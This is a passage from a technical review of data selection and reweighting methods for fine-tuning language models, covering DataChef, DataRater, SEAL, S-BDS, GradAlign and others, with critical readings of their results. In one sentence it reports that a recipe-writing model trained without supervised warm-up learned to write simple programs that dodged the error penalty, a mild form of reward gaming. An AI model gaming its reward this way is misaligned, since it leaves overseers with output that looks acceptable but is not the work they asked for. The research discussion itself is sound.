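No method won on more than two datasets, and the best one for a new dataset would be hard to guess. Among the policies, DQN scored highest on ANLI and GooglePlay, warm-start PPO on MetaHate, and PPO with RND on MMLU. The highest of seven test scores overstates what a developer could expect from choosing a method beforehand. It would be fairer to choose the method on validation data and test only that one.

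Small changes in the setup mattered as much as the choice of algorithm. CLIMB-Disc's accuracy on GooglePlay ranged from 46.2 to 68.4, depending on the clustering, the proxy, the reward and how the method represented a set of clusters. A random subset scored 58.3, so some settings did much worse than random selection. Jha and colleagues report that selection and training combined took less than half as long as training on the full pool, but they leave out the time spent finding good settings.

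They suggest that selection works best when clusters differ widely in reward, as on MetaHate and GooglePlay. Rewards varied least on ANLI, where the selected subsets fell furthest behind the full pool. This is plausible, since a selector has little to gain when all the clusters are about equally useful. Finer clusters might widen these differences. With Random-Search on ANLI, accuracy rose as the number of clusters grew from 64 to 4,096, but running time grew roughly with the square of that number.

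### Rewards without a training run

Newer selectors avoid some of this compute by using a different reward. In *DataChef*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter language model to write whole data recipes. Given a task and a list of source datasets, the model writes a program that filters, mixes and rewrites them into a training set. Fine-tuning a model on every program's output would take too much compute, so another language model scores a sample of the examples. It gives an example 1 if it is good, 0.4 if it is valid but off-topic, and 0 if it is wrong, incomplete or badly formatted. The recipe's reward is the average score, with a penalty for programs that fail.

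The model learns by group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It writes eight recipes for the same task, and each recipe's reward is measured relative to the average of the eight. This average serves as a baseline, like DVRL's moving average, but it comes from the same task, which matters when some tasks have much better data than others.

A judge's scores are an imperfect measure of how useful data is for training. Across six tasks, they had an average correlation of 0.59 with the test results of models trained on the data. That was higher than for the other measures Chen and colleagues tried, some of which had negative correlations on mathematics or code, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. The judge also scores each example separately, so its scoring doesn't account for repetition across a dataset or for what the model has already learned.

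In the main result, a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 66.7 on the 2025 AIME when trained with the most promising of 32 recipes, twice the score of the fine-tuned version released by the model's developer. A working recipe drawn at random led to a score of 30.0, while training on the best single source dataset, with some manual cleaning, led to 39.6. The learned recipe writer is therefore more useful to a developer who can test several of its recipes.

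An ablation by Chen and colleagues casts doubt on how much the judge's scores contributed to training. They gave every working program from a smaller recipe writer, with 8 billion parameters, the same reward regardless of data quality. The average judge score of its recipes fell only from 63.2 to 62.7 on familiar kinds of task and from 46.8 to 44.1 on unfamiliar ones. Much of the skill came from earlier supervised training on good recipes. Without that stage, the scores were 32.9 and 23.9, and the model wrote simple, safe programs that avoided the penalty for errors.

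The selector in *Data Agent* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2026) also needs no trusted set. It uses PPO to set a weight between 0 and 1 for each example while the model trains. The reward combines the example's current loss with the model's uncertainty about the answer, and whichever varies more across examples counts for more. Both come from a forward pass that training requires anyway. Yang and colleagues report that LLaMA-7B (a 2023 model) did 2% better on MMLU with half of the data than with all of it.

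Such a reward measures how much an example might change the model, regardless of whether the change is good. A wrong answer has a high loss, so it can earn a high reward. For noisy data, Yang and colleagues therefore add a separate signal that measures whether an input and its label match in meaning. Their method addresses redundancy in a pool whose answers are mostly correct, which is a different problem from using a trusted set to find the correct ones.

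Selectors of this kind can also choose problems for a model that is itself trained by reinforcement learning. *Actor-Curator* (2026) treats this as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options and sees a reward only for those it tries. The aim at each stage of training is to pick the problems that most improve the model's expected reward over a fixed evaluation distribution.

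### When reinforcement learning is worth the cost

A learned policy is most valuable when the developer can use it many times. DVRL's value network can score further examples in less than a millisecond each, Zhao and colleagues applied their selector to pools of one or two million sentence pairs, and Chen and colleagues' recipe writer works on tasks outside its training data. A policy that chooses among 64 clusters of one pool for one trusted set has no use after it produces its subset. In that case, the natural alternative is to search directly for a good subset, which needs no more measurements than training a policy. CLIMB-Disc measured 1,600 sets, while 500 training episodes of four steps, the number Jha and colleagues used for DQN, can require measuring up to 2,000.

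Their results provide some evidence for a learned policy. Excluding MetaHate, whose scores are hard to interpret, DQN has the highest average of any selector at 55.8, compared with 54.7 for CLIMB-Disc, 52.9 for Random-Search and 51.1 for a random subset. Its one-point lead over CLIMB-Disc could easily be chance, but its lead over the two random methods is larger and appears on all three datasets.

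If each example has a continuous weight and the goal is a low loss on the trusted answers, differentiation gives every example its own signal, as Wang and colleagues' derivation shows. There is no need to infer that signal from thousands of random decisions to include or exclude examples. Reinforcement learning is more useful for choices such as which clusters to include or which program to run, and for goals such as accuracy, which have no useful gradient.

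Rewarding accuracy directly can work better than rewarding low validation loss. On GooglePlay, Jha and colleagues ran CLIMB-Disc in six configurations with each reward, and the accuracy reward led to a better final model in all six, by between 0.1 and 15.2 points. The 68.40 in the main results came from the accuracy reward; with validation loss, the same configuration scored 65.58. But measuring accuracy required longer proxy training, about 90 seconds instead of 5 for each set of four clusters. For 1,600 sets, that is 40 hours instead of a little over two.

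## Selectors trained by differentiating through the fine-tuning

A selector trained by reinforcement learning learns by trial which choices lower the trusted-set loss. When the choices are continuous weights, their effect on the loss can be calculated by differentiation instead. The weights appear in the formula for each training step, so the updated parameters, and therefore the trusted-set loss, depend smoothly on them. The derivative of the loss shows which weights to raise and which to lower. However, fine-tuning has many steps, and differentiating through more of them requires more computation.

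### One trial step

Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, limited the calculation to a single step. Their method sets new weights for every batch. Let $g_1, \dots, g_n$ be the gradients of the pool examples in the batch, and give each example an adjustable weight $\varepsilon_i$. A trial step leads to

$$\hat\theta(\varepsilon) = \theta - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i\, g_i.$$

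Write $L_Q$ for the average loss on the trusted set and $g_Q$ for its gradient. Ren and colleagues differentiate at $\varepsilon = 0$, where the trial step has no length and $\hat\theta$ is still equal to $\theta$. The chain rule gives

$$\left.\frac{\partial L_Q(\hat\theta(\varepsilon))}{\partial \varepsilon_i}\right|_{\varepsilon = 0} = -\eta\, g_Q \cdot g_i.$$

This is the inner product from the one-step formula again. Extra weight on an example lowers the trusted-set loss exactly when its gradient agrees with the trusted gradient. The weight for the real training step is the agreement, clipped at zero and divided by the total for the batch:

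$$w_i = \frac{\max(0,\; g_Q \cdot g_i)}{\sum_{j} \max(0,\; g_Q \cdot g_j)}.$$

Without the clipping, some weights would be negative, and training would push up the loss on those examples, which tends to make it unstable. The division keeps the size of the step from depending on how strongly the batch agrees. If no example agrees, all the weights are zero and the model skips the batch.

The three candidate gradients from the earlier example, (0.6, 0.8), (3, 10) and (−0.5, 0.2), had inner products of 0.6, 3 and −0.5, so their weights are 1/6, 5/6 and 0. The method removes the harmful example but gives most of the weight to the outlier, which any ranking by inner product would also favor.

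Automatic differentiation computes all the derivatives in one backward pass through the trial step, without storing a separate gradient for each example. Training still takes about three times as long as usual.

Ren and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers with 40% of the training labels wrong. On CIFAR-10 with uniformly random errors, learned weights raised accuracy from 68.0% to 86.9%. But random weights, which ignored about half of each batch regardless of its labels, reached 86.1%. Ren and colleagues suspect that random weights act as a strong regularizer, which keeps the model from memorizing the errors. When all the wrong labels named the same class, random weights reached only 69.5%, compared with 86.7% for learned weights, so this test is much better evidence that the method can recognize errors. But in the same test, stopping ordinary training early and then fine-tuning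 on the 100 trusted images reached 85.2%.

These weights are discarded after one step. *Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) instead trains a small network that takes an example's current loss and outputs its weight. If the gradients of examples with a certain loss tend to align with the gradient on the trusted set, the network learns to give that loss a higher weight. It learned to give high-loss examples less weight when some labels were wrong, and more weight when some classes were rare. On CIFAR-100 with 40% random labels, it reached 67.7% accuracy, compared with 60.8% for Learning to Reweight, and its weights fluctuated less during training. Because the loss is the network's only input, it gives a correct but difficult example the same weight as a mislabeled one with the same loss.

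### Looking several steps ahead

A meta-gradient is the derivative of the loss after training with respect to something that shaped the training, such as the data weights. It can cover more than one step. Suppose the model trains on example $i$ in one step and on other data in the next. The trusted-set loss after both steps changes with the weight of the example at the rate

$$\frac{\partial L_Q(\theta_2)}{\partial w_i} = -\eta\; g_i^\top (I - \eta H)\, g_Q,$$

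where $I$ is the identity matrix, $g_i$ is the gradient at the start, $g_Q$ is the trusted gradient at the end, and $H$ is the Hessian of the training loss at the second step. The new factor $I - \eta H$ describes how much of the example's effect survives the next step. In a direction where the training loss curves steeply, with $\eta$ times the curvature equal to 0.9, the next step undoes 90% of the effect. After three more steps only 0.1% is left. In a flat direction where the product is 0.01, 97% is left. An example can therefore produce the largest immediate gain and contribute almost nothing to the finished model.

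Each further step multiplies the example's effect by another such factor. If an example has the same weight at every step and the curvature stays constant, its effects over infinitely many steps sum to $-H^{-1} g_i$, which gives the influence function of Koh and Liang. Gradient agreement and influence functions are thus the same calculation with the shortest and longest look-ahead, respectively.

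Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *DataRater*, used meta-gradients to train a rating network for text. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch from the pool. The rating network gives each text a number, and a softmax turns the numbers into weights that sum to 1.
2. Update a language model, called the inner model, on the weighted batch. Repeat this for $T$ steps with new batches.
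3. Measure the inner model's loss on held-out text.
4. Differentiate that loss back through all $T$ updates to the parameters of the rating network, and move them in the direction that lowers it.

The rating network has 50 million parameters. Calian and colleagues trained it with eight inner models of 400 million parameters each and averaged the resulting updates. They periodically restarted the inner models so that the ratings would reflect what is useful at different stages of learning. To filter data with the finished network, they discarded the lowest-rated share of each batch and weighted the rest equally in training.

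One test with known errors used a mix of clean text and copies in which some share of the tokens, from none to all, had been replaced with random ones. As training went on, the weights followed the share of random tokens more closely, with the most corrupted text getting the least weight. This kind of noise is easy to detect, since random tokens look nothing like language.

The main experiments concern pretraining. For models with 1 billion parameters, filtering reduced the computation needed to match training on unfiltered data by up to 46.6%. This figure accounts for the computation used to rate the texts, but not for training the rating network, which took 58.4% as much computation as training one of these models. Even at the largest saving, then, filtering reduces total computation only if the network is used for at least two models. Filtering helped more when the data was worse. On the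 Pile, a largely unfiltered collection, discarding 75% of the data worked best, and accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation, rose from 41.5% to 46.2%. On the well-filtered C4 collection, discarding 10% worked best, and accuracy rose from 50.3% to 50.8%.

The held-out text in these experiments came from the same noisy collection as the training text, so there was no cleaner trusted set. Random errors still get low ratings, because learning them doesn't help predict anything else. An error that runs through the whole collection would help predict the held-out text, so it could get a high rating. Calian and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, with human-curated conversations as the held-out set. The network then strongly favored forums, podcasts and other conversational text, but the paper gives no test scores for models trained on this selection.

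In tests with one, two, four and eight inner updates, two worked about as well as more. This doesn't show that a short look-ahead is harmless, because the 1-billion-parameter models trained for 48,000 steps and even eight updates cover only a tiny fraction of that.

### A penalty instead of second derivatives

*SEAL* (short for safety-enhanced aligned LLM fine-tuning) addresses the bilevel problem without differentiating through any updates. Its trusted set consists of safe answers, and $\sigma_i(\omega)$ stands for the softmax weight of pool example $i$. In the original problem, the model must have finished training on the weighted pool before its loss on the safe set counts. SEAL relaxes this requirement and instead charges a penalty for unfinished training. Let $L_\omega(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sigma_i(\omega)\,\ell(\theta; z_i)$ be the weighted loss on the pool. The penalty is the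 gap between this loss and the lowest value it could have with the same weights:

$$p(\omega, \theta) = L_\omega(\theta) - \min_{\theta'} L_\omega(\theta').$$

The penalty is zero when $\theta$ fits the weighted pool as well as any model could, and positive otherwise. SEAL then minimizes a single objective over both the model and the weights,

$$\min_{\omega, \theta}\; (1-\gamma)\, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) + \gamma\, p(\omega, \theta),$$

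where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty and can increase over the course of training.

The minimum inside the penalty also depends on the weights, but its derivative is simple. At a minimum, a small movement of the parameters doesn't change the loss to first order. One can therefore treat the best parameters, $\hat\theta$, as fixed while differentiating (Danskin's theorem). The derivative of the penalty is

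$$\nabla_\omega\, p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl[\ell(\theta; z_i) - \ell(\hat\theta; z_i)\bigr]\, \nabla \sigma_i(\omega),$$

which contains the losses of two models and no second derivatives. One model, $\theta$, trains on the safe set and the weighted pool together. The other, $\hat\theta$, trains on the weighted pool alone. If an example has a much higher loss under $\theta$, then fitting the safe answers has made it harder to fit that example, and its weight falls. This closely resembles Moore and Lewis's score, which also compares the losses of two models that differ in whether they have seen the trusted text.

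Keeping two models takes memory, so SEAL has a variant that drops $\hat\theta$. It assumes that a large model could bring the loss on every pool example close to zero, which makes the second term negligible. The weights then respond only to the loss under $\theta$. Some invented losses show what the shortcut gives up:

| Pool example | Loss under $\theta$ | Loss under $\hat\theta$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
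| Safe and easy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Safe but difficult | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Unsafe | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The difference singles out the unsafe example, while the shortcut gives the lowest weight to the difficult one. The experiments in *SEAL* use the shortcut.

### Safety and task results for SEAL

The pool for the main tests combined 90,000 ordinary instructions from SlimOrca, a general instruction collection, with 22,000 potentially unsafe exchanges. The safe set was as large as the pool, with 112,000 other SlimOrca examples. After training the weights, SEAL kept the top 80% of the pool and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on them. GPT-4 then compared the model's answers with those of a model fine-tuned on the whole pool. A win rate of 50% means the two models did equally well. Anthropic HH and HEx-PHI test safety, and SlimOrca tests the target task.

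| Method | Llama 3 8B: HH | HEx-PHI | SlimOrca | Merlinite 7B: HH | HEx-PHI | SlimOrca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 80% | 50.8 | 56.3 | 50.8 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 55.0 |
| DSIR | 57.6 | 54.0 | 55.8 | 62.3 | 56.4 | 53.0 |
| SafeInstr | 58.0 | 64.5 | 54.2 | 64.4 | 62.9 | 53.6 |
| SEAL | 60.2 | 69.3 | 53.9 | 76.7 | 61.5 | 55.8 |

SEAL improved safety considerably over random selection on both models, while its results on the target task were close to those of the other methods. SafeInstr, a much simpler method, keeps the whole pool and adds safety examples equal to 2–3% of its size. It achieved a good part of the same gain, and combining it with SEAL raised the HEx-PHI score of Llama 3 8B to 77.3.

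SEAL's advantage over random selection also depended on how much data it kept. In a test on Merlinite, SEAL used smaller models to train the weights. When it kept 20% of the pool, the average safety win rate rose by 14.2 or 14.5 points, depending on the smaller model, while a random 20% raised it by 15.2. Random selection may have done so well because a model that trains on less of a partly unsafe pool has less opportunity to lose its original safety training. Fine-tuning on the random subset took 3 hours, and SEAL needed at least another 14 hours to train the weights.

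When the pool had no deliberately unsafe examples, SEAL's average win rate on Llama 2 7B was 51.5%, compared with 50.8% for random selection. An alternative to filtering is to correct the model after fine-tuning. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) restored models' refusals by training them on a single well-chosen safe example, with almost no loss on the target task.

### Why the weights collapse

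In the variant with one model, the weights can end up concentrated on a small part of the pool, even if the total weight is fixed. Let $p_i = \sigma_i / N$ be example $i$'s share of the total weight. With the model held fixed, the selector minimizes $\sum_i p_i \ell_i$, a weighted average of the losses. This average is lowest when all the weight is on the example with the lowest loss. Training the model then reinforces the choice, because the model fits heavily weighted examples better and their losses fall further.

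The softmax also leaves low-weight examples almost fixed in the ranking. The derivative of the weighted average loss $\bar\ell$ with respect to $\omega_i$ is $p_i(\ell_i - \bar\ell)$, where $p_i$ is example $i$'s share of the total weight, so the derivative approaches zero as $p_i$ does. This matters for a selector that keeps the top 80%, because its cutoff falls among these low-weight examples.

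Shi and colleagues measured the effect on SEAL's Orca data with Llama 3.1 8B. The top 5% of examples held 42% of the weight, and the effective sample size, $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, was 21% of the pool. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same concentration of weight. For example, if one of 100 examples has half the weight and the others share the rest equally, the effective sample size is about 4.

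Concentrating weight on a few examples also makes the result less reliable. Verma, Tec and colleagues (2026), in *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning*, learn weights for synthetic conversations, using real conversations as the trusted set. The bound they prove on performance in new tasks has a term that shrinks only with the square root of the effective sample size. Putting more weight on the best conversations improves the fit but reduces the effective sample size, which enlarges this term. They also warn that changing the weights before the model has settled can lead to degenerate solutions, so they update the weights up to ten times more slowly than the model.

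Shi and colleagues' remedy, S-BDS, adds the term $\lambda \sum_i p_i \log p_i$ to the objective. This is the negative entropy of the weights, which is lowest when all the weights are equal. With the model again held fixed, the best weights are now

$$p_i \propto e^{-\gamma \ell_i / \lambda}.$$

If two examples have losses of 1 and 3, and $\lambda$ is twice $\gamma$, the first gets 2.7 times as much weight as the second. Without the entropy term, the first would get all the weight. For fixed losses, the entropy term doesn't change the order of the examples, so it wouldn't change which ones the selector keeps. Its benefit has to come from training, where every example keeps enough weight to influence the model and to have its own weight corrected. On the Orca data, S-BDS reduced the share of weight held by the top 5% of examples to 13% and raised the effective sample size to 78% of the pool.

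### The medical test

Shi and colleagues then compared selectors on their medical pool, in which 5,000 of the 25,000 answers were originals with high harm ratings. Each selector kept 80%, so a perfect one would have removed exactly those 5,000. The Health Score measures medical answers against criteria written by physicians. The safe rate is the percentage of answers that GPT-4 judged safe on a set of 466 patient questions.

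| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: Health Score | Safe rate | Qwen3 8B: Health Score | Safe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 15.1 | 57.3 | 30.8 | 79.8 |
| Random 80% | 14.6 | 62.9 | 31.2 | 81.8 |
| DSIR | 17.0 | 62.7 | 32.4 | 81.3 |
| LESS | 16.5 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 82.0 |
| SEAL | 18.9 | 64.7 | 31.3 | 82.6 |
| S-BDS | 19.0 | 69.3 | 31.8 | 85.6 |

S-BDS had the highest safe rate on both models, with no loss in medical quality compared with the whole pool. It led SEAL by 4.6 points on Llama and 3.0 on Qwen, or about 22 and 14 of the 466 questions. Each result comes from a single random seed, and safe rates can change by this much without any useful selection. On Llama, the random subset's safe rate was 5.6 points higher than the whole pool's, though both should contain about the same share of unsafe answers. Shorter training on the smaller subset may account for some of that difference. The judge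 is another source of error, since it agreed with clinicians on 88.8% of a sample of 480 answers.

S-BDS ranks first on both models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the experiment is too small to establish the size of its advantage and doesn't isolate the cause. Shi and colleagues report SEAL's concentration figures only for the Orca data, so it is unclear how much of SEAL's lower safe rate on the medical pool is due to collapse.

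A second experiment mixed safety data, made up of the trusted set and the selected examples, with 50,000 unscreened medical answers. For Llama, raising the safety data's share of the training examples from zero to half increased the safe rate from 38.0% to 55.6% and the Health Score from 19.9 to 21.3. Using only safety data raised the safe rate to 74.7% but lowered the Health Score to 19.8. The safe rate therefore varied by 37 points across mixtures, about eight times the difference between S-BDS and SEAL.

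### Weighting regenerated responses

Removing a pair because of its bad answer also removes a question that might have been useful. Xiao and colleagues keep some of these questions and have the model being trained write new answers to them. Their method has one weight for each question, learned by the penalty method, and another for each new answer.

Learning the answer weights in the same way would mean solving the inner problem again whenever the answers changed. Xiao and colleagues derive a formula instead. If an old copy of the model wrote answer $y$ to question $x$, its weight is

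$$r = \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}.$$

If an answer had a probability of 0.02 when the old copy wrote it and has a probability of 0.03 now, it gets a weight of 1.5. The current model also trains on the trusted set, so a rise in probability may mean that the answer fits what the model has learned there. But the formula doesn't include a comparison with a trusted answer, so a wrong answer also gets a higher weight if its probability has risen.

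They also prove when selection by weights beats direct mixing, which puts a share $\rho$ of the training objective on the pool and the rest on the trusted set. Let $a$ be the smallest increase in trusted-set loss for a model that fits the pool perfectly, and $b$ the smallest pool loss for a model that is optimal on the trusted set. Weighted selection reaches a lower trusted-set loss than mixing whenever

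$$\rho > \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.4$, mixing falls behind once the pool's share exceeds 20%. The proof assumes that one model can reach zero loss on every pool example, which is impossible if the pool has two different answers to the same question. The result also concerns loss on the trusted set, which a developer could minimize by training only on that set. It doesn't rule out collapse either, because under these assumptions the best solutions give weight only to useful examples, but putting all the weight on one useful example is as good as spreading it over several.

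In the experiments, the quality task used Alpaca-Cleaned as the pool and OpenOrca as the trusted set. The safety task used the same partly unsafe pool as SEAL, with safe examples from BlueOrca. The table gives the loss of Llama 3 8B on held-out data of the same kind as the trusted set, averaged over four runs.

| Method | Quality task | Safety task | Hours (quality task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.94 | 0.92 | – |
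| LESS | 0.88 | 0.92 | 28.8 |
| Direct mixing, half and half | 0.84 | 0.88 | 10.5 |
| Learned weights, original answers | 0.80 | 0.85 | 11.8 |
| 10% of questions with one new answer | 0.78 | 0.83 | 13.8 |
| 10% of questions with five new answers | 0.76 | – | 30.5 |

Direct mixing is the fairest comparison because it also trains the model on the trusted examples. Learned weights lowered the loss by 0.03 to 0.04 compared with mixing, and new answers lowered it by about 0.02 more. Writing five answers per question gave a small further gain but more than doubled the running time, and regenerating 20% of the answers made training unstable. In the safety task, always regenerating the answers to the lowest-ranked 10% of questions improved results slightly. The loss on the pool fell more, from 1.20 to 1.02, but part of that drop may occur because a model predicts its own writing easily. These losses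 measure how well the model predicts safe answers, which is less direct evidence of safety than judging the answers it writes.

### Derivatives compared with rewards

The main advantage of derivatives is lower variance. DVRL gives a single reward for 2,000 decisions, whereas a meta-gradient gives each example in the batch its own derivative. Updates are still noisy because they use small random batches, but an example's signal no longer depends on which other examples the selector happened to drop.

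Reinforcement learning needs less memory than meta-gradients because its rewards come from ordinary training runs, and the selector needs only the final result of each. Meta-gradients require information from every inner update, as well as Hessian-vector products. Calian and colleagues used special techniques to fit this into memory. They could fine-tune 27-billion-parameter inner models this way, but only with LoRA, and they leave open whether updating all the parameters of very large models is feasible. The penalty method uses far less memory. Training SEAL's weights with a 2.8-billion-parameter model took 28.3 gigabytes, about the same as fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Merlinite with LoRA.

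Short look-ahead biases both approaches, but not equally. REINFORCE gives an unbiased estimate for whatever training produced the reward, and DVRL trains for 200 steps before each reward. Differentiating through 200 updates of a language model would be far more demanding than differentiating through the two that Calian and colleagues used. But rewards for language models often come from short runs too, such as the roughly eight updates of Jha and colleagues' proxy. The penalty method doesn't look ahead a fixed number of steps. Its errors come from the penalty's limited strength, from models that haven't finished training and, in the variant with one model, from the assumption that every example can reach zero loss.

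This method also requires a differentiable objective, which accuracy is not. To optimize accuracy, Calian and colleagues estimated the meta-gradient with evolution strategies, which make random changes to the rating network's parameters and compare the results, so the selector again learned by trial and error.

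## Selecting again while the model trains

LESS, SEAL and most other selectors for language models choose the data before the final training run begins, so their scores don't reflect how that run changes the model. Suppose the trusted set tests two skills, and each coordinate of its gradient shows how much the model can still gain from one of them. At the start, the trusted gradient is (3, 1). An example that teaches only the first skill has gradient (1, 0), so its inner product with the trusted gradient is 3. An example that teaches only the second has gradient (0, 1) and an inner product of 1. After some training on the first skill, the trusted gradient might be (0.2, 1). The inner product for the second skill's examples is now five times that for the first's, but a selector with fixed scores would keep choosing examples of the first.

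The remedy is to score examples again during training. RHO-LOSS and Learning to Reweight do this for every batch, mostly with image classifiers. But the developer can't reuse the scores in another run, so every run needs the extra computation.

*Rethinking Data Curation in LLM Training* provides some evidence that updating is worthwhile. Its method, ADAPT, adjusts each example's learning rate during training, using similarity to judge quality. With equal computation, ADAPT did better than selecting or mixing the data beforehand, both in instruction tuning and in pretraining. But ADAPT also keeps every example and changes only how much each one counts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of updating the scores.

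### Problems instead of answers

Scores can become outdated even faster in reinforcement learning, because the pool contains only problems and the model writes the responses itself. As the model improves, its responses change, which also changes the effect of training on a given problem.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which also trained DataChef's recipe writer, is a common algorithm for this. The model makes $k$ attempts $y_1, \dots, y_k$ at a problem $x$ and receives rewards $r_1, \dots, r_k$. GRPO divides the advantage of each attempt by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The policy gradient of the problem is

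$$g(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \hat A_j\, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_j \mid x), \qquad \hat A_j = \frac{r_j - \bar r}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

This gradient points toward higher reward, so training steps follow it. If one of four attempts is correct, its advantage is 1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each. GRPO also limits how much one update can change a response's probability.

*GradAlign* applies gradient agreement to this setting. At the start of each round, the current model attempts every trusted problem, and GradAlign averages the resulting policy gradients. The model then attempts each candidate problem, and GradAlign ranks the candidates by the cosine similarity between their gradients and the trusted average. In the standard setup, a round has 5,120 candidates with 16 attempts each. GradAlign keeps the top quarter, and the model trains on these for ten steps, with 128 attempts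 per problem. Each round uses new attempts because the old ones no longer represent what the model would write.

Like REINFORCE, the method can optimize accuracy directly, because accuracy averaged over the model's random attempts changes smoothly with the parameters. If rewards are either 0 or 1, the expected GRPO gradient for a problem points in the direction that raises accuracy on that problem fastest, though the proof ignores the limit on update size. Dividing by the standard deviation changes only the gradient's length.

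With graded rewards, the division can also change the gradient's direction. Suppose three responses are equally likely and earn 0, 1 and 3 points, and the model makes two attempts. After the division, the advantages depend only on which attempt scored higher, so 3 points against 1 counts the same as 1 point against 0. The expected gradient for the three responses' logits is then proportional to (−2, 0, 2), while the true gradient of the reward is proportional to (−4, −1, 5).

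### When half the rewards are coin flips

The hardest test of GradAlign used Qwen3-8B-Base and a pool of mathematics problems, half of which had their rewards replaced by coin flips. The trusted set came from the 2022 American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), and the test sets were the 2023 AMC and two years of the harder AIME. LearnAlign compares gradients within the pool, without a trusted set. The difficulty rule picks the problems whose estimated solve rate is closest to half.

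| Method | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024–25 | Average | Corrupted problems selected, start | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 68.2 | 20.5 | 44.4 | 17.8% | 29.9% |
| LearnAlign | 61.5 | 16.6 | 39.1 | 33.5% | 47.5% |
| Random | 58.5 | 15.8 | 37.2 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Difficulty rule | 28.5 | 1.9 | 15.2 | 81.8% | 87.1% |

As in LESSER's test, the coin-flip problems looked moderately difficult, so the difficulty rule selected mostly corrupted problems and did far worse than random selection. With 64 attempts per problem, about 90% of the corrupted problems will have a measured success rate between 40% and 60%, while genuine problems range from almost never solved to almost always solved. Further training doesn't fix this, because genuine problems move out of the middle range as the model improves, while the corrupted ones stay at 50%.

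Gradients can distinguish corrupted problems from useful ones because the effects of random rewards cancel out on average. After a limited number of attempts, only noise remains, and in a space with billions of dimensions, noise is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction. Corrupted problems therefore have cosines close to zero, while useful problems tend to have higher ones.

Individual scores are still unreliable. When *GradAlign* scored the same problems twice with fresh attempts, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.30 with 32 attempts per problem, 0.49 with 128 and 0.79 with 512. The standard setup uses only 16. Keeping the top quarter can still work because the selection only has to be better than average, but many good problems will miss the cut by chance. The share of corrupted problems in the selection also grew during training, probably because the model had mastered more of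 the genuine ones, which then produced little or no gradient.

Random errors are the easiest for GradAlign to catch. A wrong answer key, by contrast, would reward the same mistake every time and give a consistent gradient. GradAlign could reject such a problem only if learning the mistake conflicted with learning from the trusted problems.

### A rare task and a large web collection

Another test targeted Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. The pool contained 4,000 Countdown puzzles and 30,000 other problems, and each selector kept 5% of the candidates. After 50 training steps, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math solved 34.0% of the test puzzles with GradAlign, 28.2% with LearnAlign, 15.2% with the difficulty rule and 10.4% with random selection. At the start, Countdown puzzles made up 92.9% of GradAlign's selections but only 7.8% of the difficulty rule's. Before training, the model rarely solved these puzzles,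 so the rule classed them as too hard. LESSER later matched GradAlign's accuracy on Countdown with less computation.

This shows that GradAlign can find a rare task without labels. However, the developer knew which problems in this pool were Countdown puzzles, and training on those alone would be a stronger baseline than random selection.

The most realistic pool was WebInstruct, a collection of 808,000 problems from the internet. Many are on topic but too simple to teach the model much.

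| Test | GradAlign | Random | Difficulty rule | LearnAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA | 35.7 | 35.5 | 31.6 | 32.7 |
| TheoremQA | 59.3 | 55.2 | 54.9 | 57.9 |
| AMC 2023 | 64.2 | 60.0 | 62.3 | 61.5 |
| AIME 2024–25 | 18.3 | 17.2 | 17.8 | 16.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (mathematics) | 57.9 | 57.1 | 55.1 | 56.6 |
| Average | 47.1 | 45.0 | 44.3 | 45.0 |

GradAlign scored highest on every test, but it led random selection by only 2.1 points on average, compared with 7.2 when half of the rewards were assigned at random. On three of the five tests, the lead was about a point or less, which could be due to chance. Gradient selection's advantage seems to depend heavily on how much of the pool is useless or harmful.

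### How much computation GradAlign adds

*GradAlign* puts the extra computation at about 65% of ordinary training. Its own formula gives a lower figure. It divides the attempts for scoring by the attempts for training, and with the standard settings and 200 trusted problems, that is

$$\frac{5120 \times 16 + 200 \times 16}{1280 \times 128} \approx 0.52.$$

A more detailed count in the appendix gives about 69%. It adds the computation for generating the candidates' attempts but leaves out the computation for generating the much larger number of attempts that the model trains on. Including both gives 52% again.

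The overhead was probably much higher in the two tests where GradAlign did best. The coin-flip test used 64 attempts for scoring. If that applied to the candidates as well as the trusted problems, scoring took about twice as much computation as training. For Countdown, GradAlign kept 5% of the candidates instead of 25%, so it scored five times as many for each problem selected. That puts scoring at about 2.5 times the computation of training. With the same total computation, a model using random selection could have trained for much longer. More training doesn't always help, though, and on WebInstruct the mathematics scores with random selection began to fall after step 120.

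### Selection without trusted problems, and selection of responses

*LearnAlign* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) selects problems that are both representative of the pool and learnable. A problem is representative if its gradient aligns with those of other problems, and its learnability depends on how often the model solves it. Weighting by learnability also corrects for response length, which distorts the size of the gradients. A model trained on 1,000 selected problems scored 77.5% on grade-school mathematics, compared with 77.0% after training on the much larger full dataset.

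That dataset was already clean and matched the target task, so agreement within the pool was a reasonable guide. In the GradAlign tests, LearnAlign beat random selection on Countdown and in the test with coin-flip rewards, but only tied with it on WebInstruct. LearnAlign can reject examples with random rewards because they don't agree with anything else in the pool, but it can't identify which of the pool's many tasks the developer cares about.

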